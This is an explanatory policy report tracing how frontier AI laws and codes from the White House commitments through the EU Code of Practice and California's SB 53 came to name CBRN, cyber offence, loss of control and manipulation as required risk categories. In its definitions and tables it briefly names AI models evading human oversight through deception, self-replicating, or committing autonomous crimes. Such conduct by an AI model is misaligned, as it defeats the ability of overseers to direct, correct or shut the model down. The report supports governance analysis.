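# Risk categories in frontier AI laws and codes, and how they steer safety work towards particular catastrophes

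## What a legal risk category is and which laws and codes use them

A legal risk category is a class of harm that a law or code names and for which it sets duties for AI developers. Authorities in Europe and the United States have written such categories for the most capable models, and whether a harm is listed affects how much analysis a developer must do. Under the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a developer must always assess whether its model could help someone build a biological weapon. It must also consider whether its model could concentrate power in a few hands, but if it concludes that the model poses no systemic risk of that kind, it doesn't have to analyze that risk further.

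Both rules are in one measure of the Code's Safety and Security chapter ("the Code" below), which the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces. A developer first lists risks that could stem from its model, working from five broad types in the Code (risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole) and a set of examples. Concentration of power is one of the examples, alongside major accidents, the environment and democratic processes. The developer then examines the nature and sources of each risk and drops any that are not systemic. To count as systemic, a risk must be specific to the high-impact capabilities of the most advanced models, have a significant impact on the EU market, and be able to spread at scale through the chain of businesses that build on the model.

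Four risks never go through this filter. The Code calls them specified systemic risks, and every signatory must assess them for every covered model: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) attacks or accidents; loss of control, meaning that humans can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model; large-scale cyber offence; and harmful manipulation, meaning the strategic distortion of what people believe or do. A developer may still find that its model's biological risk is acceptable, but it must reach that finding through tests and estimates and cannot decide at the outset that the risk does not apply.

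### The laws and codes

The Code sits under a binding law, the EU AI Act. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) reports that the Act entered into force in August 2024 and covers any provider that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. The Act's operative text gives little detail on particular catastrophes. It requires providers of the most advanced models to "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks", and CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that nobody could tell from this what to do in practice. The Code supplies the detail. The duties for general-purpose models applied from 2 August 2025. The EU has since postponed a different part of the Act, the rules for high-risk AI systems, to December 2027 and August 2028.

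In the United States, the categories have come from the states. California's legislature passed a first bill, SB 1047, in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The bill would have required developers of the most powerful models to be able to shut them down promptly (Moses, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, 2026). Newsom signed its successor, SB 53, on 29 September 2025, effective 1 January 2026 (Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025). The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes the new law as a pared-down version of SB 1047, without the shutdown requirement, the annual outside audits or the duties that began before training.

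New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 19 December 2025 and a substantial amendment to it on 27 March 2026 (Pozza, Scott and White, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, which brings back the outside audit. Neither California nor New York has an equivalent, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

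| Instrument | Status, December 2026 | Who it covers | Risks it names |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Binding; duties for general-purpose models since 2 August 2025 | Providers of general-purpose models, with extra duties for models with systemic risk (presumed above 10^25 operations) | "Systemic risk", in general terms |
| The Code (EU) | Voluntary; published 10 July 2025 | Signatories whose models carry systemic risk | CBRN; loss of control; cyber offence; harmful manipulation; any others the developer identifies |
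| California SB 1047 | Vetoed in 2024; never law | Developers of the most powerful models | "Critical harm", a defined term |
| California SB 53 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Developers of models above 10^26 operations; heavier duties above $500 million in annual revenue | Expert-level help with CBRN weapons; cyberattack or serious crime without human oversight; evasion of control |
| New York RAISE Act | Signed and amended; takes effect 1 January 2027 | As in California, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York | As in California |
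| Illinois SB 315 | Signed; takes effect 1 January 2027, with framework and audit duties from 2028 | As in California | As in California |

The last three rows are not fully independent. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) reports that New York's negotiators replaced much of the original RAISE text with California's. The definition of catastrophic risk in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* now follows SB 53 almost word for word. The Senate version of the Illinois bill, set out in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, has the same definition. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes a single regulatory template. The agreement among the three states therefore shows that the states reused one text, and is weak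 evidence that each legislature surveyed the possible routes to catastrophe and arrived at the same short list.

As of late November 2026, no federal statute overrode these laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) describes a December 2025 executive order that set up a task force to challenge state AI laws, and a pending House bill, the FRONTIER Act, that would bar states from placing new risk transparency, auditing and incident reporting obligations on developers. One of the bill's two sponsors now proposes to let more protective state laws stand. Federal pressure has already affected legislation in Utah, where a bill modelled on California's law cleared a state House committee without dissent but died in the state Senate after the White House called it "unfixable" (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill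 'Unfixable'*, 2026). California may add to its own rules. On 18 November it published non-binding recommendations for further safety legislation, as Varona (2026) reports in *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework*.

### Which models count, and how developers test them

A general-purpose AI model is one that can perform many different tasks, such as the models behind chatbots and coding assistants. American statutes use the term "foundation model" for a model that is trained on broad data, is general in its output, and can be adapted to a wide range of tasks. Frontier models are the most capable foundation models.

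Capability is hard to write into a statute, so these laws and codes use the amount of computation used in training as a proxy. A compute threshold is a number of arithmetic operations, usually floating-point operations (FLOP), used to train a model. CSET gives the European thresholds as 10^23 FLOP for a general-purpose model and 10^25 for one with systemic risk. The American statutes set the threshold for a frontier model at 10^26, ten times the higher European figure, and count computation used in later fine-tuning as well as in the original training run.

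The European compute threshold creates a presumption, while the American one is part of the definition. That difference matters because training runs keep growing. The independent experts who chaired the drafting of the Code wrote it assuming that only about 5 to 15 providers would fall under the systemic-risk duties. In a statement published alongside the final text, they warned that hundreds of models could pass 10^25 within a few years and urged the Commission to raise or supplement the threshold. In the American laws, a revenue test helps limit which developers are covered, since a developer must publish a plan for catastrophic risk only if it and its affiliates took in more than $500 million in the previous year.

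Once a model is covered, the developer has to turn a category into something it can test. A heading such as "biological weapons" includes many pathways, which are routes by which a model could lead to catastrophe. Spelling out a particular pathway is called threat modelling. (The Code uses the term "risk modelling" because "threat modelling" has a specific meaning in cybersecurity.) To model a biological attack, a developer might assume a small group with some scientific training, list the steps from acquiring a pathogen to releasing it, and mark the steps at which the group would probably fail without help.

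A capability evaluation then measures whether the AI model provides that help. Developers use sets of expert questions, simulated tasks and red-teaming, in which testers try to draw harmful behaviour out of the model. They also run human uplift studies, which compare how well people perform a task with and without the model. The Code also asks for some open-ended testing to catch unexpected behaviour, but as part of analysing a risk that the developer has already identified. Evaluators mostly build tests for harms that someone has already modelled. A legal category can therefore influence research well before any regulator enforces it, because a developer that has to assess a named risk needs threat models and tests for it.

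Developers collect all of this in a safety framework, a document that describes which risks they test for, what thresholds they set, and what they do when a model reaches one. The thresholds are often risk tiers, measurable levels of capability or risk that the developer defines in advance and ties to safeguards. The Code requires a "Safety and Security Framework" and SB 53 a "frontier AI framework". METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, wrote its *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) from the standpoint of an imaginary developer. The example draws mainly on the Code and secondarily on elements common to companies' existing policies.

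Signing the Code is voluntary, but the AI Act binds developers whether or not they sign. CSET sees a strong incentive to sign in the "presumption of conformity", which means that regulators will treat adherence to the Code as a demonstration of compliance with the Act, saving companies paperwork and legal uncertainty. However, the Code's objectives, in the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*, state that adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance. A company that declines to sign, as Meta announced it would in July 2025, has to show compliance by other means. The four specified risks do not formally bind such a company, but ignoring them would be imprudent because they indicate what the regulator is likely to expect.

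SB 53 is mandatory for large developers but gives them considerable discretion over what their frameworks contain. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a database copy of the statute, a large developer must write, publish and comply with a framework that describes how it sets its thresholds for catastrophic risk. The legislature left the thresholds to developers but used risk categories to define what the framework must address.

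### Selection, steering and entrenchment

People who worry that legal lists push safety work towards particular catastrophes usually make three claims at once. Each can be true or false independently of the others, and each needs different evidence.

Selection is the choice of which pathways an instrument names. To check it, a reader can ask whether a developer could comply without ever analysing a given pathway. The answer differs between instruments. If a model could sway an election by persuading millions of voters, the Code classes that as harmful manipulation, which the developer must assess. California's definition requires both large-scale harm and one of three kinds of conduct by the model, and lawful mass persuasion is not one of them. The European text raises concentration of power only as something for developers to consider, and the American definitions don't mention it. These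 differences don't show whether an instrument's selection is good, and a regulator with a small staff may be right to put biological weapons first.

Steering is a change in evaluation or research effort that would not have happened without the legal category. It is hard to establish because it requires a comparison with what developers would have done anyway. In SB 53, the California legislature found that the major developers had already made the frameworks that the law requires "an industry best practice". A 2026 framework with a threshold for biological weapons is therefore poor evidence that SB 53 led the developer to include that threshold. Company practice may even have influenced the law.

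Still, the law had room to change companies' testing. CSET cites a review in which fewer than half of the firms examined reported serious tests of whether their models could contribute to large-scale harm, such as through biological or cyber terrorism. A simple before-and-after comparison could mislead, because the Code took nine months to draft, with feedback from providers, who had time to adjust before the final text came out. It would be more informative to compare listed risks with unlisted ones over the same period, or companies that previously had no framework with companies that did. METR's example framework, which appeared a month after the Code and follows it closely, shows how quickly an evaluator can build legal categories into a template. But METR was illustrating compliance, so the template is little evidence of whether any company ran different tests.

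The same caution applies to funding. Charitable funders and academic researchers have no duties under these laws, so any effect of a risk category on what they support would be indirect, perhaps because developers need tests that someone has to build. Showing that the categories steer this support would require tracing that link.

Entrenchment means that a category, and the effort attached to it, persist even when evidence or priorities change. The Code dates from July 2025 and SB 53 has been in force for less than a year, so we would expect their lists to be unchanged with or without entrenchment. The rules for revision give some indication of what may follow. The chairs of the Code recommended regular reviews, for instance every two years. California's Department of Technology must reconsider certain definitions annually, starting with a report due by 1 January 2027, but the statute limits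 this review to which models and developers the law covers, and excludes the definition of catastrophic risk. A slow or narrow procedure makes entrenchment more likely, but showing that it had happened would require good evidence that a listed risk had shrunk or an unlisted one had grown, followed by a real opportunity for revision that left both the list and the testing effort unchanged.

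## Where the categories came from before they were law

CBRN weapons, offensive cyber capabilities and loss of control appeared together in voluntary commitments, diplomatic statements and company policies for about two years before the Code and SB 53 attached duties to them. Officials reused much of the wording from earlier texts, sometimes even the punctuation, so readers can often tell who borrowed from whom. It is harder to tell whether governments first got the list from AI developers or both drew on older thinking about weapons, national security and AI.

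### The White House list and its copies

In July 2023 seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) agreed to a set of voluntary commitments that the Biden administration had "brokered", in the word used by Fortune's *Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI agree to follow AI safety rules* (2023). The companies promised to red-team new models more powerful than any then on the market. According to the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), they would give "significant attention" to five subjects:

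- biological, chemical and radiological risks
- cyber capabilities
- the effects of system interaction and tool use
- the capacity of models to copy themselves or "self-replicate"
- societal risks, such as bias and discrimination

The list omits nuclear weapons, and self-replication is the only item close to what later texts call loss of control. Eight more companies joined that September (White House, *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies*, 2023).

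Both sides expected law to follow. The companies intended the commitments to last until regulations "covering substantially the same issues" came into force, and the White House promised to work with allies on an international code of conduct.

The G7 countries produced such a code within months, dated 30 October 2023 (European Commission's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Advanced AI Systems*, 2023). Its list of risks to test for is an edited and extended version of the American one. The July commitments refer to lower barriers to "weapons development, design, acquisition, or use". The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* repeats those words and adds nuclear risks and a reference to non-state actors. The cyber item is nearly identical, including a caveat that such capabilities could also be useful for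 defence. The G7 governments extended self-replication to cover models "training other models", and added threats to democratic values and human rights, and the risk that one event could start a "chain reaction" affecting a whole city or community. Inflection, which had signed in July, welcomed the code as one that "builds on existing commitments" made at the White House (Inflection AI's *We welcome the G7 Hiroshima Code of Conduct*).

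The list then entered the EU AI Act through recital 110. Recitals are explanatory passages at the front of an EU law that help courts and regulators interpret it but create no duties. Recital 110 begins with a broad account of systemic risk that includes major accidents, disruption of critical sectors, and harm to democratic processes. It then turns to risks that "international approaches have so far identified", and most of what follows is the G7 list. The recital has the same missing comma as the G7 list in "design acquisition, or use" and the same odd phrase "an entire domain activity". Two sets of drafters would be unlikely to make both slips independently.

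The recital's phrase "potential intentional misuse or unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" comes from *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK Government, 2023). Twenty-eight countries and the EU issued the declaration at the summit at Bletchley Park, England, on 1–2 November 2023. The governments, including China's, said that they were especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and that frontier systems might amplify risks such as disinformation. One reason they gave was that the capabilities behind these risks are not fully understood and are therefore hard to predict.

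### Shorter lists for the gravest harms

The White House, G7 and EU lists all put weapons and self-replication beside bias or discrimination. A much shorter list appeared on the same day as the G7 code, when President Biden signed Executive Order 14110. The order defined a "dual-use foundation model" as a large model, trained on broad data, that performs well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. CNAS's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* (2023), an annotated set of excerpts from a Washington think tank, reproduces the three examples in the definition:

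- "substantially lowering the barrier of entry for non-experts" to make or use CBRN weapons
- "enabling powerful offensive cyber operations"
- "permitting the evasion of human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation"

The order discussed bias, fraud and disinformation in its statement of purpose, but left them out of these examples.

Developers of such models had to report their red-team results to the federal government. Until the National Institute of Standards and Technology issued guidance on testing, the reports had to include any results on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, the use of tools to influence real or virtual events, and self-replication. These correspond, in the same order, to the first four subjects of the voluntary commitments made in July, just over three months earlier. The reporting requirement left out the fifth, societal risks.

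The order set this duty before anyone had firm evidence that models could do these things. Paul Scharre of CNAS called all three risks "somewhat speculative", though he saw early signs of the abilities in the best models of the time. Officials said they had chosen the 10^26 compute threshold to capture future systems, not existing ones. The order also required the Secretary of Defense to commission a study of how AI could increase biosecurity risks, so the government wrote the category before it had the study. Writing the category first may have been a sensible precaution, but it meant the definition rested on forecasts.

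President Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service, the research arm of the US Congress. By then California legislators had already used it. The version of SB 1047 dated 20 March 2024 adopted the order's compute threshold and required developers to determine whether a model had a "hazardous capability". The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024) sets out what that meant. A model had such a capability if it would make any of these harms much easier to bring about:

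- mass casualties from a CBRN weapon
- cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that do $500 million or more in damage
- damage on the same scale from a model that acts on its own in ways that would be crimes if a person did them
- "other comparably severe threats to public safety and security"

California's drafters thus set a minimum size for the harms and changed the third one. In the executive order, the third harm was the loss of human oversight of a model, while in the bill it was damage done by an autonomous model. A model that hid its behaviour from its developer without causing much damage would fit the order's example but probably not the bill's. The Future of Life Institute, which supported the bill, objected that $500 million was a very high threshold and that developers would struggle to assess it in preliminary testing. The legislature revised the wording before the governor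 vetoed the bill.

Two months later, ministers from 27 countries and an EU representative agreed on an even shorter list. The AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024) singles out two capabilities that could pose severe risks. A model might "meaningfully assist non-state actors" in obtaining or using chemical or biological weapons, or it might "evade human oversight", for instance by deceiving people or replicating without permission. The list omits offensive cyber capability and radiological and nuclear weapons. The statement mentions manipulation only as a way for a model to escape oversight, whereas the later EU Code treats it as a harm in its own right.

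The Seoul list's omission of cyber offence is hard to explain from the text, since many of the same governments had named cybersecurity at Bletchley six months earlier. The omission shows that the set of categories was not yet fixed. The governments meant to use the list to set common thresholds. The UK Government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* describes this as the first time countries had agreed to develop such thresholds.

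Developers were writing their own lists in the same period. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, tied stronger safeguards to a model's potential for catastrophic misuse and to its autonomous capabilities. OpenAI followed in December with a trial version of its Preparedness Framework, which tracked cybersecurity, CBRN, persuasion and model autonomy.

| Date | Text | CBRN | Cyber offence | Loss of control | Other risks named |
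|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | White House voluntary commitments | Yes, except nuclear | Yes | Self-replication | Tool use; bias and discrimination |
| September 2023 | Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | Biological weapons, as an example of misuse | Not a separate category | Autonomous capabilities | None as a separate category |
| 30 October 2023 | Executive Order 14110, definition of dual-use model | Yes | Yes | Evasion of human control or oversight | None, but the three are examples |
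| 30 October 2023 | G7 Hiroshima code | Yes | Yes | Self-replication; training other models | Critical infrastructure; bias; privacy; disinformation; chain reactions |
| 1–2 November 2023 | Bletchley Declaration | Biotechnology | Cybersecurity | "Unintended issues of control" | Disinformation, among others |
| December 2023 | OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (trial version) | Yes | Yes | Model autonomy | Persuasion |
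| March 2024 | EU AI Act, recital 110 (European Parliament's vote) | Yes | Yes | "Unintended issues of control"; self-replication | The G7's other risks; major accidents; disruption of critical sectors |
| March 2024 | SB 1047, "hazardous capability" | Yes, with mass casualties | Yes, with $500 million of damage | Autonomous crime, with $500 million of damage | Comparably severe threats |
| May 2024 | Seoul Ministerial Statement, severe risks | Chemical and biological only | No | Evasion of human oversight | None singled out as severe |

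### Whether governments copied the developers

In December 2024 Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, argued that the EU was building its rules around what large companies already did. The first draft of the EU Code had six risk categories: CBRN, cyber offence, loss of control, persuasion and manipulation, automated AI research, and large-scale discrimination. Hugging Face's *Systemic Risks in the First CoP Draft Comments* (2024) observed that several large developers had published safety strategies on "those very topics". The drafters needed measures that developers would accept, and developers would presumably be more willing to keep working on risks they had chosen themselves.

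Hugging Face thought this would make it harder for civil society groups and other outsiders to get their concerns recognised. It also thought a few companies would choose, frame and measure the risks without outside scrutiny, often through elaborate scenarios that other researchers could not check. It called loss of control speculative and not clearly defined, and CBRN a remote concern. It wanted more attention paid to potential harm from careless deployment, such as a worldwide computer outage caused by faulty AI-written code.

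The argument about the drafters' motives is an inference. Hugging Face took part in the drafting process, but it quotes no drafter as saying that the categories came from company frameworks. It also had an interest in the outcome, because it speaks for smaller and open-source developers and expected the list to burden them most. Its complaint about the science has had some later support. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) still describes "a notable lack of stable scientific consensus", but it covers frontier AI risk management in general and does not claim that the wrong risks are on the list.

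The draft's categories could also have come from Recital 110 of the Act. Hugging Face cited it for its references to major accidents and disrupted sectors, but the recital also names CBRN, cyber offence and problems of control, so the drafters could have taken those three from it rather than from a company framework. The draft's other categories are better evidence of its origins, because the possible sources differ on them. Persuasion was one of OpenAI's four tracked risks, while the recital mentions only the related problem of disinformation. Discrimination is in the recital but was not among OpenAI's four. Automated AI research is only loosely related to the recital's phrase about models training other models. The draft therefore looks like a mixture of sources, with some signs of company influence.

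The officials who wrote the 2023 texts could not have copied OpenAI's framework, because OpenAI had not yet published it. The White House commitments came five months before that framework and two months before Anthropic's policy. The executive order and the G7 code also preceded OpenAI's framework.

They could still have learned from what the companies were doing. In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a US Senate subcommittee that outside experts had helped test GPT-4 before its release. The California Senate Judiciary Committee quotes his list of the areas they examined, which included disinformation, hateful content and the proliferation of "conventional and unconventional weapons". Two months later Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, told senators that AI tools could greatly accelerate bioweapons efforts within two to three years. Bill Drexel of CNAS quoted that warning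 to explain why the executive order gave biology such prominence. Developers were also parties to the July commitments, which the G7 and the EU drew on heavily. We don't know which side proposed which item, so we can't tell how much the companies influenced the choice of the five subjects.

The clearest acknowledgement that a bill followed industry practice comes from California. SB 1047's author, Senator Scott Wiener, said that its duties were "in line with industry-leading best practices". The committee added that the companies it would regulate had already committed to similar safeguards at the White House. The bill would also have legally required developers to follow industry best practices. These statements are mainly about what developers should do, such as testing models and protecting them from theft, so they are weaker evidence of how the drafters chose which harms to cover.

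The industry did not agree on those harms either. Three advocacy organisations co-sponsored the bill: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice. The committee reported support from many technology companies, but a coalition of industry associations opposed the bill. Chamber of Progress also opposed it, saying that the bill forced developers to write "speculative fiction" about machines running amok. If SB 1047 codified anyone's view of catastrophe, it was the view of some leading developers and their allies, and much of the organised industry objected to it.

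### Older sources

The weapons category has the clearest origin outside AI, in arms control. The ministers' statement from the AI Seoul Summit cites the Chemical Weapons Convention, the Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention and UN Security Council Resolution 1540. That resolution, adopted in 2004, requires states to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and their means of delivery out of the hands of non-state actors. The statement also takes the terms "non-state actors" and "means of delivery" from arms control.

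The grouping of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons also seems to be inherited. The July commitments left out nuclear risks, but the executive order and the G7 code added them, completing the standard set. Yet when the order specified which test results developers had to report in the interim, it mentioned only biological weapons of the four. This suggests, but does not prove, that the drafters adopted a familiar national-security label without judging separately how much a chatbot could help with each type of weapon.

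Other parts of the order also drew on security law. Its rules for cloud providers relied on a national emergency that President Obama had declared in 2015 over malicious cyber activity. The term "dual-use" comes from export control, where it describes goods with both civilian and military applications. Writing about a 2026 order on advanced AI, the Congressional Research Service compares the models to sensors, lasers and other goods covered by the Wassenaar Arrangement, an international agreement on such exports.

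The loss-of-control category comes from researchers who study AI risk, not from weapons policy. The Asilomar Principles, which AI researchers and philosophers discussed at a conference in California in January 2017, call for people to maintain control over AI and to recognise that its risks could be catastrophic or existential. California's legislature endorsed them in 2018, five years before any developer published a safety framework. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a pause in AI training, in which it asked whether humanity should "risk loss of control of our civilization". The California Senate Judiciary Committee discussed both texts in its analysis of SB 1047, so there is a record of lawmakers borrowing from expert opinion in this case.

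Some of the developers were also among the experts, so the two groups are hard to treat as rival sources. Demis Hassabis, the founder of DeepMind, endorsed the Asilomar Principles. In 2023 he, Altman, Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, signed the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement, which compared the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. An affiliate of the Center then co-sponsored SB 1047. To rebut the charge that the threats were imaginary, the committee cited the warnings of industry leaders and academics together.

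The older sources therefore explain why officials and developers thought of these harms at all better than they explain why almost the same items, often in the same words, appear in texts from Washington, the G7 and Brussels. The items recur mainly because officials reused earlier texts, starting with one that the White House had agreed with the companies. Direct copying from a published company framework is unproven for the 2023 texts but plausible for parts of the first EU draft.

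Agreement between later texts adds little support for the categories, since most of their writers had already seen the list. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (November 2026), written by a largely Chinese group, sorts risks differently, into five areas that include information integrity, critical systems and long-term social effects. Its definition of catastrophic risk still centres on loss of control, deception, self-replication and the spread of dangerous capabilities. But one of the group's two leaders works at the University of Cambridge, and China had signed the Bletchley Declaration three years earlier, so the group didn't arrive at those terms independently.

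## How the EU Code of Practice came to require four risks

Independent experts chose the four risks that every signatory of the Code must assess, as the EU AI Act does not name them. The experts worked from November 2024 to July 2025 and wrote three drafts before the final text. They began with six risks and a broad legal definition that mentioned fundamental rights and society as a whole. In the second draft, they removed the separate entry for automated AI research. In the third, they took discrimination off the required list, and politicians who had negotiated the Act then accused them of narrowing the law.

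### The definition in the Act

Article 3(65), which the European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) reprints, sets the three conditions that a systemic risk must meet:

- The risk is "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models".
- It has a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to "public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights, or the society as a whole".
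- It can spread at scale through the businesses that build on a model.

Article 3(64) adds that high-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models.

Discrimination can easily meet the second condition, because it harms fundamental rights. The first is harder to meet because, on a strict reading, the most advanced models must create a danger of discrimination that weaker models do not.

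Recital 110 supports a broad reading of systemic risk, although a recital cannot remove one of the article's conditions. Its examples include harmful bias, discrimination and threats to privacy, and it makes clear that the list is not exhaustive. *Human Rights are Universal, Not Optional* (Lazaro Cabrera, Caroli and Harris, 2025) confirms that the recital comes "intentionally and almost entirely" from the G7 code. Caroli helped to write the Act as a European Parliament staff member.

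The Act separately defines which models carry the extra duties. Under Article 51, a model qualifies if it has high-impact capabilities, which the Act presumes when training used more than 10^25 operations, or if the Commission decides that it has equivalent capabilities or an equivalent impact. The Commission bases that decision on criteria in an annex, such as the number of businesses and people using the model. The provider of a qualifying model must assess and mitigate systemic risks, and Article 56 leaves it to the Code to identify their "type and nature".

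In December 2024 it was still unclear whether the list would stay in the Code. In a note to the second draft, the Commission's AI Office, which oversees the rules for general-purpose models, pointed out that "systemic risk" must mean the same thing for every provider, including those that don't sign the Code. The office therefore thought the list might belong in its own guidelines instead.

### Six risks in November, five in December

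The experts who chaired and vice-chaired the drafting groups published their first draft on 14 November 2024 (European Commission, *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published*, 2024). It listed automated AI research and large-scale illegal discrimination as separate categories, alongside versions of the four that were later kept (Mondaq, *EU Unveils First Draft of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*). The concern was that automated research could greatly speed up AI development, with unpredictable results (Gilbert + Tobin, *EU's draft AI code*). The manipulation category was very wide, covering misinformation, loss of trust in the media and even the oversimplification of knowledge, according to the summary in Mondaq's *European AI Office Publishes First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

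CDT Europe, the Brussels arm of the Center for Democracy and Technology, is a civil society group that works on human rights in technology policy. It objected to the order of the list. Cyber offence and CBRN came first, although CDT saw no clear evidence that the models of 2024, or those about to be released, added much to the danger from existing technologies. Discrimination came last, despite extensive research showing bias in models already in use. CDT objected partly because it expected providers to put the named risks first, which would leave small companies with little capacity for anything else.

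CDT also asked the drafters to delete two words from the discrimination entry: "large-scale", because it could lead developers to neglect small minorities, and "illegal", because EU law does not cover some relevant grounds, such as socio-economic status. It proposed adding child sexual abuse material, intimate images made without consent, invasions of privacy and mass surveillance. It wanted narrower language on manipulation, since political campaigns and advertisers also try to persuade people.

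The chairs received 354 submissions on the first draft and published the second on 19 December. The second draft explicitly separated "selected systemic risks", which signatories had to treat as systemic, from "additional risks for consideration". Accounts differ on whether this division was new. Lazaro Cabrera and colleagues trace a two-tier approach to the first draft, and CDT, commenting on that draft, also mentioned additional risks the drafters were considering.

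This draft of the Code has five selected risks: cyber offence, CBRN, "large-scale, harmful manipulation", "large-scale, illegal discrimination" and "loss of human oversight". Automated AI research moved into the last of these, whose definition gives the example of automated research capabilities that could greatly accelerate AI development and lead to unpredictable models. The chairs also put automated research on a separate list of capabilities that can be sources of risk, alongside self-replication and long-horizon planning. They explained that a capability is not itself a risk, but that developers should consider it when they analyse risks.

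The move kept the subject in the Code but changed what a developer would look for. Very fast automated research had been a danger in its own right in the first draft, but in the second it mattered as part of a failure of oversight. If a company used a model to pull far ahead of its rivals while its managers stayed fully in charge of the model, the first draft's category would have covered the case more naturally than the second's.

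The chairs narrowed the manipulation entry, as CDT had wanted. Its examples are now large-scale election interference and coordinated campaigns that harmfully distort public discourse, knowledge and behaviour, and it no longer includes loss of trust in the media. In the discrimination entry, the chairs kept both words that CDT had asked them to delete, and they excluded deliberate misuse of a model and the lawful exercise of free expression.

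In the December wording, the chairs were already describing discrimination as something other than a product of advanced capability, which anticipated the later argument. The manipulation entry refers to risks "specific to high-impact capabilities of models", while the discrimination entry refers to "model propensities", meaning tendencies in how a model behaves.

Large-scale illegal discrimination remained mandatory in this second draft, although some accounts say it became optional. Signatories "commit to treating the following as systemic risks", and discrimination is one of the five risks listed. The additional group, which signatories had to consider when looking for further systemic risks, covered other harms. It included major accidents, dependence on a small number of models, surveillance, privacy infringements, child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images, along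 with any other large-scale harm to, for example, democratic processes, economic stability or the environment. CDT had therefore got most of its proposed harms into the Code, though only in this weaker group.

### How the chairs chose

The second draft also lists the considerations the chairs used to pick the five risks. They took some from Article 3(65), including whether a risk is specific to high-impact capabilities. Others concern how quickly the harm happens, whether it cascades through society, whether anyone can reverse it, and whether a few people or events could have a very large effect.

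The chairs' remaining considerations were practical. They asked whether major international frameworks, such as the G7 code, already recognised the risk, and whether a model provider could meaningfully assess it. They also looked for "established practice", meaning that some model providers, scientists or others had already shown how to assess at least part of the risk.

These practical considerations favour risks for which tests exist, and developers had built many of those tests for risks they had chosen themselves. Hugging Face had inferred from the first draft that company practice was influencing the list, and here the chairs name providers' existing work as one of their reasons. The chairs also preferred internationally recognised risks, so the 2023 lists, which officials had largely copied from one another, had a further effect on the Code.

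But the considerations did not settle which risks belonged on the list. In December the chairs judged that discrimination met them, even though "specific to high-impact capabilities" was already listed first. The Act did not change over the next three months, so the law alone can't explain why the chairs then took discrimination off the list. They must have read the "high-impact capabilities" condition more strictly or given other reasons more weight.

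### The third draft takes discrimination off the list

The third draft came out on 11 March 2025, after 336 submissions on the second draft (European Commission, *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published*, 2025). Lazaro Cabrera and colleagues report that it required assessment of only the four risks now in the final Code, and they confirm that discrimination moved in this draft. Gilbert + Tobin's *EU's general purpose AI code* likewise says that fundamental rights moved out of the core definition in the third draft.

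The drafters put discrimination in an appendix of other risks for "potential consideration". The appendix also covers risks such as those to critical infrastructure, freedom of expression, privacy, the environment, financial stability and democratic processes. The drafters grouped the risks in this weaker list under headings that repeat the interests named in the second condition of Article 3(65) of the Act, from public health to society as a whole.

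The third draft also changed what being on that list meant for developers. The second draft had required them to define risk tiers for every systemic risk they identified, but the third required tiers only for the four selected risks.

| Text | Risks that signatories had to treat as systemic | Discrimination | Automated AI research |
|---|---|---|---|
| First draft, 14 November 2024 | Cyber offence; CBRN; loss of control; automated AI research; persuasion and manipulation; large-scale discrimination | On the main list | Separate category |
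| Second draft, 19 December 2024 | Cyber offence; CBRN; harmful manipulation; illegal discrimination; loss of human oversight | On the required list | Example of loss of human oversight; source of risk |
| Third draft, 11 March 2025 | CBRN; cyber offence; loss of control; harmful manipulation | On the optional list | No separate category |
| Final text, 10 July 2025 | The same four | Covered by the broad type "fundamental rights", subject to the test for systemic risk | No separate category |

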